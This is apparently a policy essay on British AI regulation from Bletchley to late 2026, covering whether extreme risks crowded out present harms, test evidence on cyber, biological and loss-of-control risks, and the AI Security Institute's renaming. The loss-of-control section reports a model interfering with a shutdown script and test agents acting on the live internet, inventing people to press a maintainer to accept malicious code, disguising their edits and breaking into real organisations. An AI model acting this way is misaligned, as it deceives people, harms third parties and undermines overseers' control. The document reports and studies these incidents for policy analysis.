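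The campaigners' strongest grievance is the law on automated decisions, but it counts against displacement as an explanation. Data protection law already gave people some protection against decisions made entirely by computer. The Conservatives set out to loosen that protection in a data bill first introduced in July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared and nearly a year before Sunak announced his summit. Labour kept the main idea. Both governments gave the subject plenty of attention and decided against the campaigners because they thought lighter rules would help the economy. Nothing suggests that they would have chosen differently if nobody had mentioned loss of control.

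Displacement is more plausible where ministers did nothing. Civil-society groups asked in early 2024 for a bill on algorithms in the workplace, and the TUC published a draft that April. The Conservatives did not take it up, and Labour left it out of its main employment law of 2025. But both governments had other reasons not to adopt it, including employers' wishes. Ministers never introduced the frontier AI bill either, so it took up no time in Parliament, though officials must have spent some time on it.

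The same law can also address both kinds of risk. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP and former minister, told the Commons that the institute's testing of models before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Grok is a frontier model and the images were a present harm, so requiring developers to submit models for testing might have helped, as long as the testers looked for sexual images as well as biological weapons.

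### The summit and its fringe

The claim that extreme risks displaced present harms is strongest when applied to the prime minister's own attention. Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a polemic against the summit, counted three paragraphs on existential risk at the end of the government's 62-page AI strategy of September 2021. Two years later, existential risk was a reason to hold an international summit.

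*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces part of the change to May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Sunak. They discussed how severe existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit, an idea that a Lords committee had raised in 2018. In June Sunak announced the summit, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The companies' access to him supports the campaigners' complaint about who got to set the agenda, especially as ministers disbanded two of their own AI advisory bodies in the same few months, but it doesn't show that the companies were wrong about the risks.

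The people who had no such meeting held their own events. The AI Fringe ran from 30 October to 3 November 2023, in London and elsewhere, and aimed to include communities that debates about AI usually leave out. It was not a protest, and its partners included Google DeepMind, Accenture and Barclays as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla. Connected by Data, one of the three groups behind the open letter, helped edit the report that followed, but the other two, the TUC and the Open Rights Group, were not listed as partners.

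Members of the People's Panel, which Connected by Data ran, spent four days at Fringe sessions, questioning experts and trying out AI tools. Most of their seven recommendations concerned how people would live with AI and who would decide:

1. A global body to govern AI, which would include citizens and the global south.
2. A British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions.
3. Education about AI in schools, workplaces and communities.
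4. Training for workers, possibly paid for by a levy on employers.
5. A continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being.
6. A shared vision of AI that serves human needs.
7. Transparency, for example a "black box" recorder whose contents investigators could open when something went wrong.

The panel was not hostile to AI, and a facilitator said several members left with fewer fears than they had arrived with. Its members did not ignore loss of control either, since a flight recorder would be as useful after that as after a wrongful arrest. They were most insistent about enforcement. One member asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" The question applied equally to the voluntary testing agreement that governments and companies were reaching at Bletchley that week.

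The civil-society groups called the institute's focus on frontier AI "too narrow" because it left out systems the government itself was introducing, such as tools to advise the public on pensions and tax. They wanted the institute to study AI where people use it, as the civil-society statement from Bletchley had proposed. Industry contributors agreed that talk of exceptional future scenarios drew attention away from AI's immediate effects, but they also wanted the government to prepare for existential risks.

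The Fringe gave people outside Bletchley a platform but no power over the summit. Its organisers were encouraged that the government's response to the white paper consultation, in February 2024, mentioned bias, privacy and skills, but officials had been consulting on those subjects since the previous spring. The civil-society groups had hoped to get new law through the data bill, which they called the only vehicle available in the near term. That bill would have loosened the rules on automated decisions, and it fell a few months later when Sunak called the election.

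In 2023, attention to extreme risks crowded present harms out of the summit and much of the prime minister's own work on AI. The evidence does not show that this made the public less concerned about present harms, reduced regulators' funding or stopped Parliament from passing laws. That assessment could change with access to records that outsiders rarely see, showing how officials divided their time between the summit and the white paper, which funding requests ministers refused and what advice ministers received about regulators' powers. A survey of MPs and civil servants would also help, because they make the choices that Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not have to make.

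The assessment of the Information Commissioner's powers that Greg Clark had asked Mian for would be an especially useful record of this kind. If officials had put off a proper assessment because they were busy with Bletchley, the campaigners would have a clear case of displacement, but if nobody had ever planned one, the neglect began before the summit.

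## Were the risks speculative? What testing has shown since 2023

Critics in 2023 called extreme risks improbable, distant or untestable. After three years of tests on successive models, we can now check those claims, though not the displacement claim. A fair assessment compares what a critic said in November 2023 with what people knew then, as well as with what they found out later.

### The evidence at the time of Bletchley

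Almost all the tests that researchers had finished by then suggested that existing models were not very dangerous.

On cyber-attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, reported that GPT-4 could draft phishing emails but was no better than existing tools at exploiting software flaws, and worse at finding new ones. On loss of control, the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources without help, and found them ineffective. Later that year its researchers gave four AI agents (language models set up to act step by step on a computer) twelve tasks that a system surviving on its own might need to do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment and colleagues, 2023) reported that the agents managed only the easiest.

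When Sarah Kuszynski cited RAND's preliminary finding that language models could help in planning a biological attack, nobody had published a proper comparison of planning with and without them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest published RAND's full results in January 2024 and reported no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with a chatbot and teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI published a trial with 100 biologists and students. Those who could use GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

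Nick Clegg was right that the models were weak, and British officials had said much the same. They disagreed about the next few years. Matt Clifford expected much more capable models because companies were spending so much more on training them, but nobody could work out from a training budget how likely a cyber-attack was. His forecast could fairly be called speculative, as could the critics' confidence that the danger was a long way off.

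### Cyber-attacks

The AI Security Institute's first results, published in May 2024, showed that the models it tested could solve cyber exercises meant for school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that models were completing about half of the tasks it considered suitable for an apprentice, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

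The institute also estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and tracks the length of the tasks that models can finish alone. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that this length at first doubled every eight months, that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The first rate is nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second is more than fivefold.

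A model that does well on separate tasks may still fail to carry out a whole attack, so the institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. With the same computing budget, a model from August 2024 completed fewer than two steps on average, while one from February 2026 completed nearly ten. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete all 32, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished the range that spring.

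The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route through it. The institute spent the next five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on cyber defence, helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has no planted route, and its defences include software that watches each machine for attacks. An agent starts without a login and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, compared three OpenAI models. The figures below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity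 simulation*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The count for GPT-6 Astra excludes a twelfth run that an unrelated fault cut short. The "five hours" in several headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Its specialists, who test models for a living, underestimated the pace of progress, whereas Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists and the one about truck drivers had overestimated it.

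The result also counts against the best technical argument from 2023. Harish Tayyar Madabushi had found no emergent ability to reason in language models and concluded that they held no hidden hazards. But the Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on earlier ranges. He may still be right that making models bigger would not have produced this on its own, because developers have also changed how they train them, but the institute did find a hazard he had not expected.

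Several conditions made the test easier than breaking into a well-run company. A mistake in the set-up gave the agents access to internal systems that they should have had to reach for themselves. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. One standard Windows protection was also off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and, unlike those of most companies, used no cloud services, though this may not have made the task easier. Other conditions made the test harder, as the agents had no internet access and no human to steer them. The institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

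Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

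The fact that the safeguards were off is reassuring only while companies control access to their models, because users can remove the safeguards from an open model. Clegg and Yann LeCun mostly did not address this objection in 2023. Haigh cited the institute's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best ones, and expected open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

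Outside the laboratory, attackers already use AI. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, said that the NCSC had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But according to NCSC findings summarised in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, and their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. That fits Ciaran Martin's warning that officials who fear one spectacular attack can neglect the flaws that criminals exploit every day. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expected AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals.

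One of the November attacks hit the Department for Work and Pensions and forced it to take some services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, but investigators had not finished their work and the government had not identified the tools or the attackers. Benefit payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost. In 2023 campaigners had cited the same department's software as an example of present harm to disabled people. If Burnham is right, the kind of misuse that worried the summit's organisers has now disrupted services for benefit claimants.

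Tests have measured AI's capability for cyber misuse, and critics who called it untestable or distant were wrong. The harm has been only partly measured, because most of the evidence is counts of reported incidents, and nobody has yet caused mass harm this way.

### Biological weapons

In the institute's first results, from May 2024, several models answered expert written questions in biology about as well as people with doctorates. By late 2025 the institute had found that the best models beat such experts at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments. It had also found that beginners who used a model were much more likely to write a workable plan for producing a virus than beginners with only the internet.

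Making a virus takes manual skill and practice as well as a workable plan, and a beginner may not know which mistake to ask about. The best test of whether AI helps with the laboratory work is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, they assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

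The trial's main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore does not support the fear that a chatbot of that generation could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

So few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large difference, and therefore could not rule out a smaller effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The gap was clearest in growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

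The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models. Cyber ability grew so much over the same period that the trial is weak evidence about current models, though a sceptic can fairly answer that people always call reassuring results out of date. The participants were beginners, and people with some training might gain more from advice.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each released models with stricter biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help someone cause biological harm. Both companies described the safeguards as a precaution, so they show only that the companies were uncertain whether the danger existed.

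Researchers have partly measured the biological risk. They have found that models have extensive biological knowledge and can plan, but the one large laboratory trial found that they gave no significant help. There is also no public case of an attacker using AI to make a biological weapon, although such attacks would be so rare and secret that the lack of a known case is weak evidence. An attack of this kind may still be improbable, but the label "science fiction" fits the risk less well than it did in 2023.

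### Loss of control

Loss of control requires several things at once, which makes it harder to test, so researchers have tested the parts separately.

One part is a model's ability to self-replicate, which means copying itself to other computers and keeping the copies running. The institute's test for this, RepliBench, has 65 tasks, such as obtaining computing power and money. In April 2025 the institute reported that in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but that it struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put success on the institute's self-replication tests at 5% for 2023 models and 60% for 2025 models. These tests measured what models could do in controlled conditions when told to. The institute had no evidence that models were trying to copy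 themselves unprompted.

Researchers have also tested whether models allow themselves to be switched off, the question on which LeCun and Stuart Russell disagreed. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models a series of problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then examined the experiment and found that o3 complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the problems. They thought the model had been confused about which instruction mattered more. That explanation is less alarming than an instinct for survival, but a model that ignores a shutdown because of confusion may still be a problem for its operator.

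The most direct evidence came by accident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when agents that the institute was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff had run seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. The 19 actions came from 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

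In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the proposal, the agent edited its earlier work to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

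Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five, involved such actions. That rate is not a sound basis for predicting how often the model would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and some later agents built on the work of earlier ones.

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents to stay off other people's systems. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute could not say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

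The incident is relevant to Russell's argument about the robot that fetches coffee. The agents deceived people because it helped them finish the task they had been given, and nothing suggests that they wanted power or feared being switched off. LeCun was right that machines did not inherit the drives of animals, but these agents didn't need such drives to deceive people.

The institute could stop the agents, so the incident was not a full loss of control. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and the agents did not try to break out of their isolated machines or attack the institute's own systems. But the activity had begun three days earlier, and only a general security alarm caught it, because nobody was watching the test as it ran. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September, after tightening its controls, according to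 AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AI companies had similar accidents that summer. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jungco reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* that they also got into four other public services during the same test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. AISI concluded from these incidents and its own that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their remit during internal research, as well as from people misusing public models.

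The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether these incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. The institute's incident is hard to explain that way, because the institute has no product to sell and GitHub, where the agent proposed its code, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules. A more serious objection is that all of these incidents occurred in tests where people had removed ordinary protections and set agents to attack things. The institute had no clear sign of similar behaviour in ordinary use.

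### The institute's letter of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions prime ministers, that the world was close to a "tipping point". He was relying on a letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Like Rishi Sunak in 2023, Burnham added that he did not want to be alarmist.

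De Zoete and Burnikell were worried about AI companies using AI to build their next models. If a system could design a better one without human help, and that one could design another, changes that used to take years might happen much faster. They said this prospect, which they called recursive self-improvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". Inc. Russia (2026) lists their evidence. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six working days' worth of work each day, up from half a day's worth at the start of the year.

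They also thought partial automation was dangerous. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. This resembles the slower route to losing control that officials had described in 2023.

The letter is explicitly a forecast. It leaves open when AI research will speed up and by how much, and says that shortages of computing power or training data might slow it, as might the models' difficulty with ambiguous results. Many of its figures were the companies' own estimates, and Anthropic had used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude did. Neither company had reported developing a model with no human involvement. Still, the letter was written with better access to the evidence than the experts Sunak quoted in 2023 had, and the institute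 had recently underestimated how fast models would improve at cyber-attacks.

Such forecasts have not persuaded some prominent sceptics. LeCun, who has left Meta to start his own company, still thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan, who commented on the government's paper in 2023, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and cautious about handing over important work. They thought catastrophic failure to make AI do what people intend was by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They argued that a system that pursued its goals recklessly would fail at small tasks first, so nobody would trust it with large ones.

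The summer's incidents support half of that argument. The agents failed in tests, before anyone had trusted them with anything important, and the institute and the companies found the failures and tightened their controls. But Narayanan and Kapoor were relying on early failures staying small, and an agent with internet access can do real damage during testing. Their argument is also about deployment to customers, while the letter focuses more on companies using models internally before anyone outside has seen them.

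The risk of losing control of AI has been partly measured. Researchers have shown that models can do many of the things loss of control would require, and agents have acted against their operators' intentions in the real world. No one has yet measured whether a model could keep doing so after its operators tried to stop it. Existential risk is also unmeasured, and no experiment can test it directly. People who called that risk speculative were right in 2023 and still are, although that is little evidence about how likely it is.

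### Clegg's "proximate" risk

Clegg wanted ministers to concentrate on more immediate problems, above all AI-generated disinformation in the 2024 elections. His concern was also a forecast, and researchers could check it within a year.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tracked the elections as they happened. They found 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. They found no evidence that AI had measurably changed any of the results. In November 2024 they reached a similar conclusion about the American presidential election, though they said they did not have enough data to be sure. They did find that false AI content had inflamed arguments and spread other people's disinformation further, and that voters had begun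 to doubt genuine material.

Clegg wrote Meta's review, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, published in December 2024. He reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation Meta's fact-checkers had rated in the year's major elections, and that foreign influence campaigns had gained little from generative AI. He also reported that in the month before the American election, Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates and President Biden.

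Meta had an interest in this conclusion, and its measure has gaps because fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post, may miss some fakes, and cannot read private WhatsApp messages. But the Turing Institute, which had no such interest, found much the same thing. Clegg's forecast of disruption was too gloomy for 2024. The warnings may have helped prevent that disruption by leading companies to prepare, and people who worry about biological weapons can make the same argument.

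In a 2025 study involving the institute, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. The models changed people's minds, and the techniques that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Participants had agreed to talk to the models, but most voters never talk to a campaign's chatbot, so the experiment does not show how many votes such a chatbot would change.

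Researchers counted the AI fakes that spread openly during the 2024 elections and found few, but nobody has measured what people shared in private or how it affected their votes.

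## Why the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said that deciding what counted as bias was not the institute's job. The new name can look like a late victory for people who had called the Bletchley agenda science fiction, because "security" sounds more down to earth than "safety".

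The documents Kyle and his department published that month don't support this reading well. They give his public reasons, but his other motives have to be inferred, because no official appears to have published an account of who proposed the new name, or when.

### What Kyle announced

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name brought the institute "into line with what most people would expect" it to be doing. He said its staff were scientists and should not be politicians, so they were not looking into freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". They were studying whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and how it "could undermine human control".

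The practical changes were modest. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models' dual-use scientific abilities. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and to share the results with allies.

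The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before, although ministers had listed bias among its likely subjects in 2023.

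The press release listed weapons, cyber-attacks and crime but not loss of control. That may be why Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be focused on the danger of "AI running amok". But Kyle had said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was stronger than Rishi Sunak's language in 2023, when he called such a loss one of the most unlikely cases. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, also said it still took the control of "AGI-like systems" seriously, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*.

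Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons science committee. He repeated a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said that Britain must not ignore these risks. He made the same point that day in a written statement, which a minister repeated in the Lords (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

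The letter also addressed who would now monitor bias, which Meyer had asked the government without getting a reply before publication. Kyle said his department was doing this through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. As he described them, neither involved testing frontier models for bias, so it is unclear who would do that part of the institute's original job.

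The table compares these documents with the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the institute published in May 2025.

| Document | Loss of control | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | Not mentioned | Not a focus |
| Munich speech, 14 February | "Catastrophic" | Not for the institute's scientists to define |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | A risk Britain cannot ignore | Handled elsewhere in the department |
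| Written statement, 24 February | A risk Britain cannot ignore | Handled elsewhere in the department |
| Research agenda, May | One of six risk areas, under "autonomous systems" | Not among the six |

### Paris, three days earlier

The AI Action Summit in Paris, which ended on 11 February, continued the series begun at Bletchley. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration, described the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that the French hosts had turned the event towards investment and innovation, and that people who wanted to present work on security threats or companies' safety plans had to do so in hotels around the city. From the opening address onwards, he wrote, delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

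Ó hÉigeartaigh added that discussion of current harms was also "notably muted". If talk of extreme risks had kept present harms off the agenda at Bletchley, Paris was a chance to discuss them, but the hosts gave the time to economic opportunity. One summit is weak evidence, but it suggests that attention withdrawn from one kind of risk may not go to the other.

JD Vance, the US vice president, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). According to RUSI, *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the summit's statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental effects or the United Nations.

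Sixty countries, including France, China and India, endorsed the final text, which promised "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). The United States and Britain refused. Many observers thought the Americans objected to the language about inclusion. The British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address national security. It denied following the United States (Jackson, 2025, *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*).

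Britain's complaint was accurate, since by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account the draft was vague and barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley. But Britain had deliberately kept the Bletchley Declaration general too, and governments do not usually refuse to sign a text that commits them to nothing just because it is vague. It is reasonable to suspect that Britain had a further reason, though this does not show what the reason was.

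### What the institute did next

Kyle and his officials did not announce the closure of any team, but the institute changed some of its language. Politico, quoted by Transformer, found that the institute's website now gave "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts" as a reason for evaluating models. References to AI "harming individual welfare" or creating "unequal outcomes" were gone.

Work on loss of control continued and grew. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists its posts by date. In August 2024, under the old name, staff were planning research on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe), focusing on loss of control. In March 2025, under the new name, they described their approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In April they published work on controlling AI agents and RepliBench, the self-replication test. By February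 2026 the institute's Alignment Project had chosen 60 research projects to support, and its total funding had reached £27 million.

In the research agenda of May 2025, the autonomous systems team planned to study whether models could get round the measures meant to control them, and how inclined they were to attempt "severely misaligned actions", such as trying to escape human control permanently. Staff also planned to test for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The researchers probably knew that these subjects were speculative.

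Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, reviewed this work in *Reflections on AISI* as he prepared to leave in 2026. He acknowledged "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat" from loss of control. When the institute began its research on control, no AI company had defences for its staff to test, so they simulated them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced the kind of monitoring he had in mind. Irving does not discuss the change of name, and nothing in his account suggests that it interrupted the research.

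The institute also kept working on harms to society. Two of its six risk areas, societal resilience and human influence, covered problems such as overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and chatbots that manipulate their users. The agenda described societal resilience as new work for 2025. In April 2025 the institute named 20 projects that had won its systemic safety grants, and in September it published a study of whether chatbots misinformed voters. The government had ruled out only work on bias and freedom of speech, although Fortune (2025) had reported that the institute would no longer look at AI-fuelled disinformation.

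The institute's staff chose to study risks that could lead to severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models made worse, and that a government research body was well placed to tackle. Bias in a frontier model could arguably meet the first two conditions. The Dutch and Australian benefits systems that campaigners had cited would fail the second, so the institute would probably not have studied them under either name.

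### Who objected, and who did not

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had been at Bletchley, objected at once. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, called protection against national security threats "an essential duty of any government" but was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, Say reports in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He thought the change was out of step with what the public wanted and expected. Kyle had justified it by appealing to what most people would expect, but neither man cited a survey.

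According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Most of these scandals, like the campaigners' cases from 2023, fell outside the institute's remit. His stronger point was that ministers had promised to tackle wider social risks through the institute and had not made clear what would replace that work. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the decision "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

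Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, which had signed the 2023 open letter, focused instead on the new partnership with the defence laboratory. She argued that frontier models were themselves a danger to national security, because attackers could exploit their flaws or extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate this, but feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would approve models for military use too early. She also wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. She had reason to raise this, because the institute was testing Anthropic's models and Kyle, on the day he announced its new name, also announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's AI in public services.

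People who worked on extreme risks were calmer. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on", according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, from the Center for AI Policy, another American safety group, advised against arguing over names so long as the US institute kept working on dangers inherent in AI systems as well as on misuse. Transformer, a newsletter sympathetic to these concerns, went further and called the British change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". It argued that combining AI ethics with safety in 2023 had made safety harder to act on, because politicians who disliked one part would reject the whole.

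### A concession to the critics?

Kyle removed bias from the institute's remit, though campaigners had wanted the government to cover it, and kept loss of control, which critics had called speculative. If he had been giving way to the science-fiction charge, we would expect him to have dropped or played down loss of control, the risk those critics found hardest to believe. The campaigners who wrote to Sunak in 2023 might have hoped for the opposite decision on both.

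Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation complained that the government was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025). The Center wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good uses of the technology.

Some of the evidence fits a weaker version of the explanation, that the critics changed how ministers talked. In Munich Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He described state hackers using AI to write malicious code, and criminals who stole $25 million using a live deepfake on a video call, and said these "aren't distant possibilities". That is an answer to people who thought the government was preoccupied with the far future. The criminal misuse team took on harms that people were already suffering, which Nick Clegg might have called proximate. But Kyle used his examples to support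 the institute's existing work, and in the same speech he told his audience to think about "tomorrow, too, and the day after that". No document from that month mentions the critics of Bletchley, so even their influence on his language is a guess.

### Washington

If Kyle wanted to please the Trump administration, he would have acted soon after it took office, avoided words it disliked and kept the parts of the institute it might value. He did most of this. Trump returned to office on 20 January and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Vance mocked safety on 11 February, and Kyle dropped the word from the institute's name three days later, at a conference where Vance was also speaking. The new name emphasised weapons, hackers and allies, and Kyle praised American companies for having "shown the lead" on security. He also promised that testing would not be a barrier to market access.

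When Kyle said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech, he was ruling out something it had not set out to do, since ministers had given it no role in policing speech in 2023. Vance accused European governments, including Britain's, of restricting speech in his own address in Munich that day. A disclaimer about bias and speech would reassure an American conservative more than most British voters, but it might also have been meant for British people who associated work on disinformation with censorship.

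Vance's Paris speech probably did not cause the change by itself. Three days later, Kyle announced the new name along with a new team, arrangements with two other departments and a deal with Anthropic. Officials could hardly have put all that together in three days, although they could have added the name late. American politicians had also begun to avoid the word "safety" before Trump's return. In 2024 a congressional committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, and Axios reported that he planned to reintroduce it.

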